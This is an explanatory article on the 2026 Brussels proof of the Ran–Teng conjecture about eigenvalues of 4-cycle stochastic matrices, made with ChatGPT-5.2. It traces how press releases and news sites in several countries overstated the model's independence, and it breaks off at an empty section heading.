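# International press coverage of the Brussels proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture with ChatGPT-5.2

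## What the Brussels researchers proved

The Ran–Teng conjecture, published in 2024 by the mathematicians André Ran and Zhixuan Emily Teng, concerns the eigenvalues of a small family of 4×4 matrices. In a February 2026 preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review, five researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) described how they had proved it with help from ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), a version of OpenAI's chatbot that reasons at some length before it answers. News sites in many countries reported the proof, some as the first time ChatGPT had solved an unproven problem.

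A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people believe to be true but nobody has proved. It becomes a theorem once somebody proves it. Most of the coverage explained this but skipped the mathematics, even though the conjecture can be stated with little more than school algebra and complex numbers.

### Four states in a ring

A row-stochastic matrix is a square table of nonnegative numbers in which every row sums to 1. Such a table describes random movement between states: the number in row 2, column 3 is the probability that something now in state 2 will be in state 3 one step later. The conjecture concerns four states in a ring, with only two moves available from each. The process stays put or it goes on to the next state, so half of the table is zeros:

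```
A(α, β, γ, δ)     to 1    to 2    to 3    to 4
from state 1      α       1−α     0       0
from state 2      0       β       1−β     0
from state 3      0       0       γ       1−γ
from state 4      1−δ     0       0       δ
```

Matrices of this shape form the 4-cycle family. The four Greek letters are the probabilities of staying in each state. Each can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, because at 1 the process would never leave that state. In a later paper on rings of any size, *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) treat the pattern as a series of stages with random waiting times. A stage with staying probability α lasts 1/(1−α) steps on average, so α = 1/2 gives an average of two steps.

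An eigenvalue is a number, possibly complex, by which a matrix stretches or rotates some direction. Suppose each state of a random process has a value, and together these values form one of those directions, with eigenvalue λ. Then the expected value after t steps is the starting value times λ to the power t. If λ is a real number between 0 and 1, the pattern fades. If λ is nonreal, of the form a + bi with b different from 0, the pattern also turns as it fades, so the expected values oscillate. Such a number can be plotted as a point in the plane, a units to the right and b units up.

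To find the eigenvalues of a 4-cycle matrix one solves a single equation:

(λ − α)/(1 − α) × (λ − β)/(1 − β) × (λ − γ)/(1 − γ) × (λ − δ)/(1 − δ) = 1

The number 1 always solves the equation, since each of the four fractions is then 1. The other solutions change with the four probabilities. *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Vagenende, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026), the self-contained write-up that four of the five researchers posted in May, shows that the real solutions fill the whole interval from −1 to 1. The conjecture is about where the nonreal solutions can lie.

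### What was known before

Mathematicians had long ago settled the version of this question without forced zeros. According to the survey *The NIEP*, Kolmogorov asked which complex numbers can be eigenvalues of a row-stochastic matrix of a given size, and F. I. Karpelevich gave the general answer in 1951. *The Karpelevič Region Revisited* (2020) defines the Karpelevich region, named after him, as the set of all eigenvalues of all row-stochastic matrices of a given size. The region lies inside the circle of radius 1 around 0, and its lower half mirrors its upper half.

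For 4×4 matrices the part of the region to the right of the vertical axis has a very simple shape. A point a + bi with a and b both at least 0 belongs to it exactly when a + b ≤ 1, which describes a triangle with corners at 0, 1 and i. (The rest of this section keeps to b above 0, because everything below the horizontal axis is a mirror image.)

Forcing some entries of the matrix to be zero can only shrink the set of possible eigenvalues. It is usually hard to say by how much, and the question is still open for most such subclasses, as Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues note in their February 2026 preprint, *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs*.

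Ran and Teng had been working on this kind of question. Ran belongs to the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, a different institution from the VUB despite the similar name. His staff page gives his research areas as linear algebra, operator theory, and systems and control theory, and the university's list of mathematicians includes him as a retired professor. He and Teng published *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three* in *The Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra* in 2024. The paper is mainly about 3×3 matrices, which it analyses completely. For three states in a ring, the zeros cut the region back along an arc of a circle.

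The paper adds some remarks on four dimensions, among them two conjectures. Conjecture 20 is the one about the 4-cycle family. It uses the expression

G(a, b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b²

and proposes that every nonreal eigenvalue a + bi of a 4-cycle matrix lies in the part of the Karpelevich region where a > 0 and G(a, b) > 0. The curve G = 0 plays the role that the arc of a circle played for three states.

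Slides from a talk Ran gave on the joint work, while the question was still open, show most of the reasoning behind the formula. Ran and Teng's *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in low dimensions* gives three pieces of support for it. The first is a plot of the eigenvalues of 10,000 randomly generated 4-cycle matrices. The second is that when the process can stay only in the first state, so that β, γ and δ are all 0, the matrix's nonreal eigenvalues fall exactly on the curve G = 0, which makes the curve a plausible edge. The third is a way of reaching the points between the curve and 1, which comes up again in the theorem below.

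This was good evidence, but more computing could not have turned it into a proof. A random sample can miss an exception. It is also unlikely to reveal much about the edge itself, because a 4-cycle matrix has an eigenvalue on the curve only when three of its four staying probabilities are exactly 0, and a random draw almost never produces such a matrix.

### The theorem

The Brussels researchers proved the following. If a + bi, with b above 0, is an eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix, then

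- 0 ≤ a ≤ 1,
- a + b ≤ 1, and
- G(a, b) ≥ 0.

Conversely, each point with b above 0 that meets these conditions comes from some choice of α, β, γ and δ. The theorem has "at least" where the conjecture has "greater than" because the theorem also covers matrices with staying probabilities of 0, whose eigenvalues can lie exactly on the curve.

In the picture, the first two conditions give the triangle with corners 0, 1 and i. The third removes the thin sliver between the triangle's vertical side and the curve G = 0. This curve runs from i down to 0 and bulges slightly to the right, reaching its rightmost point, a = 1/6, at a height of about 0.55.

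Three points, all easy to check by hand or with a pocket calculator, show how the conditions work.

When all four staying probabilities are 1/2, the equation becomes (λ − 1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and its solutions are 1, 0, 1/2 + i/2 and 1/2 − i/2. For the point 1/2 + i/2, the sum a + b is 1, so it lies on the slanted side of the triangle. The bracket in G is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so G = 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, which is positive. Multiplying by this eigenvalue turns a point by 45 degrees, so a full turn takes eight steps. The process also takes eight steps on average to get round the ring, at two steps per state. Each step shrinks the pattern to about 0.71 of its size, so a sixteenth of it is left after a full turn.

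If only the first state delays the process, with α = 1/2 there and 0 at the other three, the equation is λ⁴ − λ³/2 − 1/2 = 0, whose solution in the upper half-plane is λ ≈ 0.1195 + 0.8138i. Here a + b is about 0.93, so the point lies slightly inside the slanted side. The bracket in G is about 0.796 and its square about 0.634. Adding 2a² ≈ 0.029 and subtracting b² ≈ 0.662 gives 0 to within rounding, so the point is on the curve, as Ran and Teng's second piece of evidence requires. The rhythm also lasts longer with less waiting in the ring, since each step now keeps about 0.82 of the pattern.

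The third point is i/2, where a = 0 and b = 1/2. It passes the first two conditions, but G = 0.0625 − 0.25 = −0.1875, so no 4-cycle matrix has i/2 as an eigenvalue. Squaring the matrix from the first example, the ring with every probability at 1/2, gives a 4×4 row-stochastic matrix that does. Squaring a matrix squares its eigenvalues, and (1/2 + i/2)² = i/2. The squared matrix describes two steps of the ring at a time. Its first row is 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0, and the third entry is the probability of a jump of two states, which is not allowed in a 4-cycle matrix. So i/2 is in the Karpelevich region but outside the smaller region of the theorem.

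The same thing happens along the vertical axis. With a = 0, G reduces to b²(b² − 1), which is negative for every b between 0 and 1, and this leaves only i. An eigenvalue on that axis means a quarter turn at every step, and a process on a ring that moves at most one state at a time can produce that only if it never stays in the same state.

### How far the theorem goes beyond the conjecture

Conjecture 20 only places the nonreal eigenvalues inside a region, and it would still be true if large parts of that region contained none. The researchers also proved the converse, that every nonreal point in the region is such an eigenvalue. Their theorem therefore gives the exact region, which is more than Ran and Teng had conjectured.

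The extra part was easier, and much of it was already in Ran's slides. Any 4-cycle process can be made lazier by having it do nothing with some fixed probability at each step and follow the old rules otherwise. The result is still a 4-cycle matrix, with higher staying probabilities. Each eigenvalue moves along a straight line towards 1, and it moves further the lazier the process is. For matrices whose eigenvalues lie on the curve G = 0, these lines together cover the whole region. Ran and Teng point this out, and in May Vagenende and colleagues use the same construction to prove the converse in about a page.

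The slanted side of the triangle was not new either. It comes from Karpelevich's theorem, and matrices with four equal staying probabilities have a nonreal eigenvalue at every point of it except the corner at 1. Nobody had been able to show that no eigenvalue lies in the sliver to the left of the curve. This is Conjecture 20, and the Brussels researchers proved it by adapting a method from 1946 to the 4-cycle family. Ran remarks in the slides that the hard part of such problems is usually finding a matrix for every point of a proposed region, but for this family those matrices were already known.

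### The preprint and its purpose

The five authors, Brecht Verbeken, Brando Vagenende, Marie-Anne Guerry, Andres Algaba and Vincent Ginis, all work at the VUB's Data Analytics Lab, and Ginis is also at Harvard. The conjecture was close to their field, as Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry had written a paper in 2025 on the eigenvalue regions of another special class of row-stochastic matrices. According to the preprint's statement of contributions, Verbeken built the proof together with ChatGPT, and he, Vagenende and Guerry checked the final version.

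Verbeken and colleagues posted the preprint on arXiv, the public server where mathematicians share new papers, on 21 February 2026. It includes the theorem and successive drafts of its proof, but the main text is a case study of how the work went, with links to seven chat sessions. For this paper, they write, "the goal is to describe the process, not the final product". They promised a clean mathematical version separately, and it followed in May.

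The researchers call the process vibe-proving, which means developing a proof through sustained conversation with a language model. The name comes from "vibe-coding", the habit of writing software by telling such a model in ordinary words what the program should do. The researchers point out that the comparison is limited, because a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas somebody has to check every step of a proof, and one hidden gap can invalidate the whole argument.

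The word "consumer" in the preprint's title also matters. By early 2026, specialised systems had already produced new mathematics, some working with little human help. Verbeken and colleagues wanted to know whether individual researchers could make real progress with a consumer model, which anyone can use through an ordinary account or subscription, as long as people did the checking.

A theorem about four states in a ring would normally have interested only a few specialists in matrix theory. It became news because the researchers used ChatGPT, which millions of readers already had on their phones, and because the story was easy to sum up in a headline.

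## How the wording changed from preprint to headline

VUB issued a press release about the proof on 16 March 2026, 23 days after the researchers posted the preprint. Phys.org, a science news site that also carries press releases, published a version the same day, and the popular-science site SciTechDaily rewrote the release as an article. The preprint was a case study of people working with ChatGPT, but SciTechDaily reported in its headline that ChatGPT had solved a problem by itself for the first time.

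The idea that ChatGPT had worked by itself was already in the university's press release. SciTechDaily's headline added "the first time" and "geometry", but the article is more careful than the release in some places.

### What the university added

The preprint's abstract is cautious. Verbeken and colleagues do not claim to be the first to do anything. They offer "early evidence" from a single case study, and they write that the case study "resolves" Conjecture 20, which gives sole credit to neither ChatGPT nor the researchers. They say the model was most useful in the search for a proof, while human experts "remain essential for correctness-critical closure", meaning finding and repairing anything that would make the proof wrong.

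In the preprint, the researchers use "autonomous" to describe other people's specialised systems, not their own work with ChatGPT. Three weeks later, VUB headlined its press release about their proof *Chatgpt can autonomously provide mathematical proofs* (2026). In the subtitle, the Data Analytics Lab solves the conjecture "with commercial language model". By the end of the first paragraph, the credit has moved to ChatGPT, which "could independently solve a mathematical problem".

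Further down, ChatGPT is said to have developed the structure of the proof largely by itself, "with minimal human intervention". This is easier to defend if "structure" means only the overall plan of the argument, since the researchers credit the model with proposing a workable plan early on. But a plan still needs a lot of work to become a correct proof, and in the preprint they list choosing the problem, stating the target theorem and finding the errors among the human contributions. They do not call the human share small anywhere in the abstract.

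Some of the odd phrasing may come from translation. VUB wrote that ChatGPT developed "the structure of the evidence", where "proof" would make more sense, and that a proven conjecture turns into a "theorem (theorem)". Somebody probably translated the text from Dutch, which uses the word *bewijs* for both proof and evidence. A translation error could explain one strange word, but it is a less convincing explanation for "autonomously", "minimal" and two uses of "independently", which all suggest that ChatGPT worked with little human help.

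In the release, the lab also presents itself as "one of the first" to show that a commercially available large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can come up with new proofs independently. VUB attributes this sentence to an unnamed "short description", and it is not in the preprint's abstract. The claim is fairly limited, since it leaves room for earlier demonstrations and covers only models on sale to the public.

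At least one of the researchers went further in the release than in the preprint. Vincent Ginis says in the release that people often think such systems can only reformulate their training data, and adds, "Glad we can dispel that misconception with our work as well." In the preprint, he and his co-authors list as a limitation that the proof strategy stayed within a classical template. They write that the model's main contribution was to assemble that template and adapt it to the 4-cycle family, "rather than introducing a fundamentally new method". The release omits this limitation. The two statements are compatible, since fitting an old method to a new problem takes more than repetition.

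VUB kept the preprint's cautions in its release and repeated them several times. It wrote that human experts were "essential" for checking correctness, that people are "still crucial" for the final verification and for closing gaps, and that AI can contribute to original discoveries if humans supervise it. Co-author Andres Algaba ends the release by saying that human verification is now the bottleneck and takes time. All of these cautions come in the third paragraph or later, so anyone who read only the headline and the opening would have missed them.

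VUB left the mathematics out of its release. It used a whole paragraph to explain what a conjecture is but didn't say what this one was about, and it never mentioned matrices, eigenvalues or states in a ring. The only clue is the phrase "Spectral Region Characterisation" in the preprint's title. Journalists who wanted to describe the result had to open the preprint.

### What the news sites changed

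Phys.org credited its article to Frans Steenhoudt, VUB's press contact for science and research, who had also written the release. The article's opening sentence matches the release's except for the tense of a verb, and its second sentence mentions the arXiv server instead of giving the preprint's long title. The headline, however, became weaker in this first step from the university to the news. Steenhoudt's *ChatGPT can provide original mathematical proofs, researchers show* (2026) drops "autonomously" and presents the claim as something researchers have shown.

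SciTechDaily reworded nearly every sentence outside the quotations, which hides how closely its article follows the release. Both texts have eight paragraphs, on the same subjects in the same order, from the announcement and the meaning of "conjecture" through the seven chat sessions to Algaba's closing remark. SciTechDaily added a short introduction at the top, two subheadings and a full reference to the preprint, but apparently no reporting of its own.

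SciTechDaily's quotations all appear word for word in the release. It quotes only Verbeken, Ginis and Algaba by name, all of whom co-wrote the preprint. Neither Ran nor Teng comments on the proof, nor does any other mathematician from outside the VUB. SciTechDaily did change one attribution. VUB had taken the sentence containing "one of the first" from its "short description", but SciTechDaily writes that the researchers "note" it.

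SciTechDaily weakened some of VUB's claims. It changed "minimal human intervention" to "limited human input", and wrote that ChatGPT developed "much of" the proof's structure where VUB had written "largely". It also placed a warning that "human verification remains necessary" above its first paragraph, while VUB first mentions human checking much later.

Other changes made the claims stronger. VUB wrote in its opening sentence that it is possible to develop proofs "using commercial language models", which allows for a person using them. SciTechDaily wrote that the models "can produce original mathematical proofs". "Independently" became "on its own", which is blunter but means much the same. The introduction also mistakenly describes vibe-proving as "a new AI reasoning method". Vibe-proving is a way for a person to work with a model, and it doesn't change how the model reasons.

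The headline goes well beyond any of this, presenting the proof as the first time that ChatGPT had solved an unproven geometry problem. "The first time" comes from "one of the first", which is in both the release and the article, but the headline writer dropped "one of" and the restriction to commercially available models. The writer also applied the claim to ChatGPT, whereas VUB had made it about its own lab's demonstration.

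"Geometry" is harder to trace because the word appears in neither the release nor the article below the headline. The headline writer may have taken it from "region" in the preprint's title, but that is a guess. By 31 March the word had appeared in other headlines, including Roya News' *ChatGPT Solves Previously Unproven Geometry Problem* (2026).

The table compares the texts on five points. For Phys.org it covers the headline only, because the opening lines hardly differ from VUB's.

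| Text | Who solved the problem | Was it a first? | The human part | Branch of mathematics | The theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbeken and colleagues, abstract | A "case study" with ChatGPT | "Early evidence" | "Essential" for correctness | Matrices and their eigenvalues | Described in outline |
| VUB, release | ChatGPT, "independently"; the lab in the subtitle | "One of the first" | "Minimal" for the structure, "essential" for checking | None | Absent |
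| Steenhoudt, Phys.org headline | ChatGPT "can provide" proofs | No claim | No mention | None | Absent |
| SciTechDaily, article | ChatGPT, "on its own" | "One of the first" | "Limited" for the structure, "essential" for final checks | None | Absent |
| SciTechDaily, headline | ChatGPT | "The first time" | No mention | Geometry | Absent |

The last column matters because a reader who knows that the theorem is about four states in a ring can judge how big a result it is and check whether the label "geometry" fits. Without the theorem, readers can judge the result only by the adjectives. One SciTechDaily reader complained in the comments that the article never explained what the proof was about, and the release doesn't explain it either.

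### Exaggeration in other press releases

Researchers have studied this kind of change mainly in health news, where a misleading story can affect what readers do about their health. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. The researchers wanted to find out whether exaggerations in the news began with journalists or were already in the releases.

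They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. They checked advice to readers, claims about cause and effect from studies that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. An example of the second is a release announcing that wine increases the risk of cancer when the paper reported only that wine drinkers had higher rates of it.

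*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the earlier study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time, two researchers coded every text.

| Study and type of exaggeration | Releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release did not |
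|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues: advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Sumner and colleagues: cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Sumner and colleagues: animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Bratton and colleagues: advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Bratton and colleagues: cause and effect | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Bratton and colleagues: animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The two sets of figures are almost the same for claims about cause and effect. About four in five stories exaggerated when the press release did, and fewer than one in five when it did not. The pattern for animal research also held up. The pattern for advice disappeared, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition was at fault. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist sensibly added that nobody should overindulge, that counted as exaggerated advice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in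 Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) asks the same questions about press releases from scientific journals and reports broadly similar results.

All of these studies are observational, so they don't show whether changing a press release would change the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this with a randomised trial in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases shortly before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. They suggested headline and main-claim wording that matched the strength of the evidence for the first group, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect for the second, both for the third, and only a change to an irrelevant word for the fourth, the control. The press offices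 could refuse the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which treatment each release had received.

The effect was small. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had tried to align the release with it, against 52% where they had not. For the articles' main claims, the difference was smaller, 62% against 60%, and could easily have been due to chance. One reason for the small effect is that many releases in the control group were already careful. Another is that press offices turned down many of the suggested changes, accepting 35 of 59 to main claims but only 9 of 22 to headlines.

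When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the releases by their final wording, the gap was much wider: 60% of news headlines matched the evidence when the release did, and 32% when it did not. This comparison was not randomised, and press offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways. The trial therefore supports the idea that releases influence headlines, but does not show how strongly.

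The wording of press releases can improve. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found that unsupported claims of cause and effect fell from 28% of relevant releases in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the first study came out. They say that other causes, or chance, could explain the drop.

### What the health findings can explain here

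None of this research covers mathematics or AI, and none of it measured words like "independently" or "the first time". Nobody knows how often press releases about AI overstate what a system did alone, so neither the 33% nor the 81% gives the odds for a case like the Brussels proof. "May cause" and "causes" are also easier to rank than degrees of independence, which depend heavily on which part of the work one means.

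Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that journalists who never saw a press release might read the paper and exaggerate it in the same way. The body of SciTechDaily's article can't have arisen this way, because its paragraphs and quotations match VUB's release, so in this respect the evidence is better than the statistics. "On its own" rewords VUB's "independently", and to that extent the case fits the usual pattern of exaggeration that starts at the university.

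"Geometry" does not fit it, and "the first time" fits only in part, since VUB had raised the question of priority without claiming it. Adams and colleagues note that the journalist writes the article but a sub-editor normally writes the headline. The sub-editor is one step further from the press release, which may explain how a fairly careful text ended up under this headline. However, their trial followed large national and international outlets, and SciTechDaily may work differently.

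Sentence order also matters. When Sumner and colleagues coded claims about cause and effect, they used only the title and first two sentences of each release and story, because news writing puts the main claim first. In VUB's release, those lines contain "autonomously" and "independently" but no cautions. This test is harsh on a release that mentions human checking four times, but the result is probably close to what a busy editor would take from it.

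The stronger wording in VUB's release could be justified if Verbeken and his co-authors were too modest about ChatGPT's contribution. The health studies treat the paper as the standard, but Sumner and colleagues concede that some papers may be too cautious. Whether this one was depends on what happened in the chat sessions, which a comparison of the abstract with the release cannot show.

It isn't obvious that the press office is to blame for any exaggeration. Scientists and press officers usually draft a university's releases together, and the scientists approve them, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible. They see competition between universities and pressure on journalists to produce more in less time as the underlying causes. It is not publicly known who chose the word "autonomously" for the Brussels release, but three of the five authors provided quotations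 for it.

When the 2014 study appeared, Ben Goldacre, who wrote *Bad Science*, proposed that journals treat press releases as part of the scientific publication and print criticism of them as they would of the paper (quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings*). This would not have worked directly for the Brussels proof, since VUB was publicising a preprint and no journal was involved. A link from the preprint to the release would have served a similar purpose, because readers could then have easily compared "essential" with "autonomously".

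The stronger wording may not have been needed to get attention. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated claims of cause and effect led to at least one news story, against 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The replication found 57% and 56%. But in a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. They also report an experiment in which trainee journalists chose between releases that differed only in the strength of the claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither detectably affected their choices. The trainees said they went mostly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience, and a story about ChatGPT had both without the word "autonomously".

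## Reports in Korea, Europe and elsewhere

News sites in Jordan, France and India also reported the proof. Their articles show some of the ways the wording changed after the university and SciTechDaily published their accounts, but three articles are too few to show how common any particular change was. There may well be other reports. Searches in Korean, Turkish and Russian found none, not even one that ZDNet Korea may have published in February, before the press release. No search covered Czech, Polish or Spanish news sites.

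Roya News, the English-language site of a Jordanian television channel, published its article on 31 March 2026; the other two reports described here are undated. *A first*, on the French popular-science site Techno-Science, reported that ChatGPT had solved a mathematical conjecture. The site gives only the writer's first name, Adrien, and lists French, German, Spanish and Portuguese versions alongside the English one. The Mainstream, an Indian site that covers technology and business, published *ChatGPT generates original proof for unproven Geometry problem in breakthrough study*.

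| | Roya News | Adrien | The Mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source named | A "new study" by the Brussels lab | arXiv | A study by the Brussels lab |
| What ChatGPT did | "Independently solved" the problem | "Autonomously solved" the problem | Developed "much of the proof" independently |
| What people did | Checked that the proof was correct and complete | Talked with the model, checked the result and fixed the "last inaccuracies" | Checked the logic and the mathematics |
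| Was it a first? | "The first evidence" | "A first", in the headline only | No claim |
| Branch of mathematics | Geometry | None | Geometry |
| The theorem | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### From "one of the first" to "a first"

Roya News wrote that the work marks "the first evidence" that a commercial model can produce original proofs independently, whereas the lab claimed only to be "one of the first". Roya News attributed the stronger claim to the researchers, but it does not appear in their preprint. The preprint's title begins with "Early Evidence", and someone may have combined this with "one of the first", though this is a guess.

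Adrien uses "a first" in the headline but never explains it. It could mean the first conjecture proved by any AI, the first proved by ChatGPT, or the first that anyone had proved with a model on an ordinary subscription. These are very different claims, particularly as specialised systems had already produced new mathematics. Adrien comes closest to explaining the phrase in the article's opening, which expresses surprise that a tool "accessible to everyone" could take part in creating new proofs. This describes well what interested the Brussels researchers, who had put the word "consumer" in their title, and it is clearer than anything in the other two articles. The Mainstream doesn't mention that the model was commercial.

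The Mainstream calls the work a "breakthrough" in its headline, picture caption and text, but doesn't claim that it was a first. One earlier example would refute a claim to be first, but nobody can say exactly what would refute "breakthrough", which makes the word safer for the writer and less useful to the reader.

### Who did the work

The university had credited ChatGPT with developing the structure of the proof largely by itself. Roya News credited it with "most of the proof's structure", and Adrien wrote that the model provided the "main architecture", which means much the same. The Mainstream left out the word "structure" and wrote that ChatGPT developed "much of the proof" with little human help, which is a considerably bigger claim.

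The same site's picture caption says ChatGPT "helps prove" the conjecture, which is the most accurate short description in the three articles. However, the headline directly above it credits ChatGPT with generating the proof.

Adrien's article contains a similar mixture. He writes in one sentence that ChatGPT "autonomously solved" the problem, and in the next that it provided the architecture of the proof after several sessions of dialogue with the researchers. Both could be true if "autonomously" only means that the main ideas came from the model, but the article doesn't explain this. Brecht Verbeken's own remark fits the weaker reading better. According to both Roya News and The Mainstream, he had expected ChatGPT to *assist* in solving open problems, and was surprised by how quickly and efficiently it went.

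All three sites reported that people still had to check the proof. Roya News stressed this most, which is surprising given its headline. It mentions human checking six times, first in a bullet point above the article and again in the opening sentence. It does better than VUB's own release on the test that Sumner and colleagues used for health news, which looks only at the title and the first two sentences. The other two articles fail the test because they mention the checking only further down.

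The reports are less clear about what the checking involved. Adrien describes it as final verification and fixing the "last inaccuracies", which sounds like correcting typing errors. Roya News and The Mainstream mention gaps, which are much more serious in a proof. Both also report that the proof went through four versions, but neither explains why it needed more than one. A sentence on what was wrong with the earlier drafts would have given readers a better idea of how much of the work people did.

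The articles don't mention any of the other human contributions. In the preprint, the researchers also credit people with choosing the problem and stating the theorem to aim for. Readers of these articles could easily have thought that ChatGPT found the conjecture by itself, or that someone just pasted it in and waited for a proof.

Two of the sites also changed what the researchers had said about AI in general:

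- Vincent Ginis had objected in the release to the idea that such systems can only reformulate their training data. In The Mainstream, he objects to the belief that they can only "recombine existing knowledge". The difference looks small, but recombining existing knowledge is a fair description of ChatGPT's main contribution according to the preprint. The paraphrase therefore has Ginis denying something close to what he and his co-authors had written.
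- Andres Algaba's remark that checking is now the bottleneck comes with some optimism in Roya News, where he expects models to go on streamlining the process. Adrien attributes a more specific prediction to the scientists, that models will get better at helping with the verification itself. The Mainstream reports only that verification takes time and expertise.

Two outlets also simplified the comparison with vibe-coding. Roya News describes how AI programming progressed from simple tools to "semi-autonomous" code generation, and The Mainstream adds that researchers think mathematics could develop the same way. Neither mentions the researchers' caveat that proofs are harder to check than programs.

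### What the French site explained

Of the three, only Techno-Science tried to teach its readers something beyond the news. About half of Adrien's article is two short explanations, one of conjectures and one of large language models. Neither is specifically about the Brussels proof, which causes some problems.

Adrien correctly gives observations and partial results as reasons for believing a conjecture, and Ran and Teng had both. Adrien then writes that proving a conjecture can take years or even centuries, which is true of some famous problems, and that it is "always a landmark event in the discipline", which is wrong. Mathematicians regularly publish proofs of small conjectures that only a few specialists ever hear about. The Ran–Teng conjecture was two years old and had been a side remark in its paper, but a reader who knew nothing else would have thought that ChatGPT had settled a great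 question.

Adrien also describes the problem as "related to" a conjecture by Ran and Teng. It was the conjecture.

The second explanation, by contrast, is that language models don't understand meaning as people do. Adrien writes that they find statistical patterns and, given a mathematical problem, can combine concepts they have learned into something that "resembles a proof". Whether such models understand anything is disputed, but the article treats the question as settled. "Resembles" is also too weak for the end result, since the researchers finished with a real proof. But a person working with ChatGPT does have to be ready for a draft that looks like a proof and may contain errors. The article then calls the model's role "complementary", a few paragraphs after reporting that it had solved the problem autonomously.

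The article's general explanation is in some ways closer to the preprint than the news at the top. It describes combining known ideas and having people check the outcome, which is roughly how Verbeken and colleagues describe the work. Adrien doesn't make the connection, and a reader might well take the first half as the finding and the second as standard background.

Neither half explains the theorem. Explaining row-stochastic matrices would have taken about as much space as explaining conjectures did, and it would have shown readers the size of the problem. None of the three sites mentions matrices or eigenvalues. They also don't mention that the paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, although a reader who knows what arXiv is could work this out from Adrien's source line.

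### Where the wording came from

None of these sites names SciTechDaily's *For the first time ChatGPT has solved an unproven math problem* as a source. But SciTechDaily had reworded most of the press release, so if an article uses SciTechDaily's words instead of the university's, its writer probably started from SciTechDaily or from another site that had.

| | What the models can do | ChatGPT worked | Human share | Why people believe a conjecture |
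|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUB | It is "possible to develop" proofs "using" them | "Independently" | "Minimal human intervention" | "Many examples or indications" |
| SciTechDaily | They "can produce original mathematical proofs" | "On its own" | "Limited human input" | "Patterns or repeated results" |
| Roya News | They "can generate original proofs" | "Independently" | "Minimal human assistance" | "Recurring patterns" |
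| Adrien | They "can produce original mathematical proofs" | "Autonomously" | No estimate | "Observations or partial results" |
| The Mainstream | ChatGPT "can generate original mathematical proofs" | "Independently" | "Limited human input" | No reason given |

The Mainstream's wording is the easiest to trace to SciTechDaily. It uses SciTechDaily's exact phrase "limited human input" and repeats "can generate original mathematical proofs" from the introduction that SciTechDaily wrote for its article. It also uses the word "geometry", which first appeared in the coverage in SciTechDaily's headline. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but it is unlikely that all three are.

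Adrien's source line is misleading. It gives arXiv, which suggests that Adrien worked from the preprint. But the article includes Ginis's comment about training data, which comes from the press release, and its sentence on what commercial language models can produce matches SciTechDaily's opening almost word for word. It contains nothing about the mathematics that would have required opening the preprint. The source line may have come from SciTechDaily, which gives a full reference to the preprint. The word "autonomously" is weak evidence either way. It appears in VUB's headline, but it is also what one would expect if somebody translated "on its own" into French and another person or a program translated it back into English.

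The Jordanian article is harder to place. "Geometry" and "recurring patterns" suggest SciTechDaily, while "independently" and "minimal" are the university's words. Roya News may have used both texts. Translation offers another explanation, because Roya's channel broadcasts in Arabic and the English article has several signs of having passed through that language:

- Zhixuan Emily Teng has become "Ting". Arabic normally leaves short vowels out and has no separate letter for this one, so a translator going back into English has to guess.
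- Nobody had "officially" proven the conjecture until now. No authority makes proofs official, but the Arabic word *rasmi* means both "official" and "formal", and SciTechDaily had written that a conjecture is not yet "formally proven".
- The Data Analytics Lab has become the "Data Analysis Laboratory", at the "Free University of Brussels". This is a correct translation of the university's name, but it would do equally well for the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles, which is a different institution.

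If this is right, "limited" could have become "minimal" when the text was translated into another language and back, and there is no need to assume that anyone at Roya read the press release. Roya's direct quotations from Verbeken and Algaba also differ from the wording in the release, so anyone who quoted the two men from Roya News would be quoting a translator or an editor.

No one at any of the three sites seems to have asked a mathematician outside the VUB about the proof. Ran and Teng appear in these articles only by name, and the comments from the Brussels researchers are all versions of what they said in the press release. Sites in Jordan and India both described the conjecture as a geometry problem, very probably because both took the word from the same headline, but a reader who found both in April might reasonably have taken the agreement as confirmation. Techno-Science published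 a single article in five languages, which could look like coverage in five countries.

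## Three readings of the result

People who wrote about the Brussels proof, or commented on the articles, came to three conclusions: that ChatGPT solved the problem, that ChatGPT and the researchers solved it together, or that little of note happened. They mostly agree on the events. The proof took seven chat sessions and four drafts, and people checked it. They disagree about who deserves the credit and whether the result deserves much credit at all.

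### Who has commented

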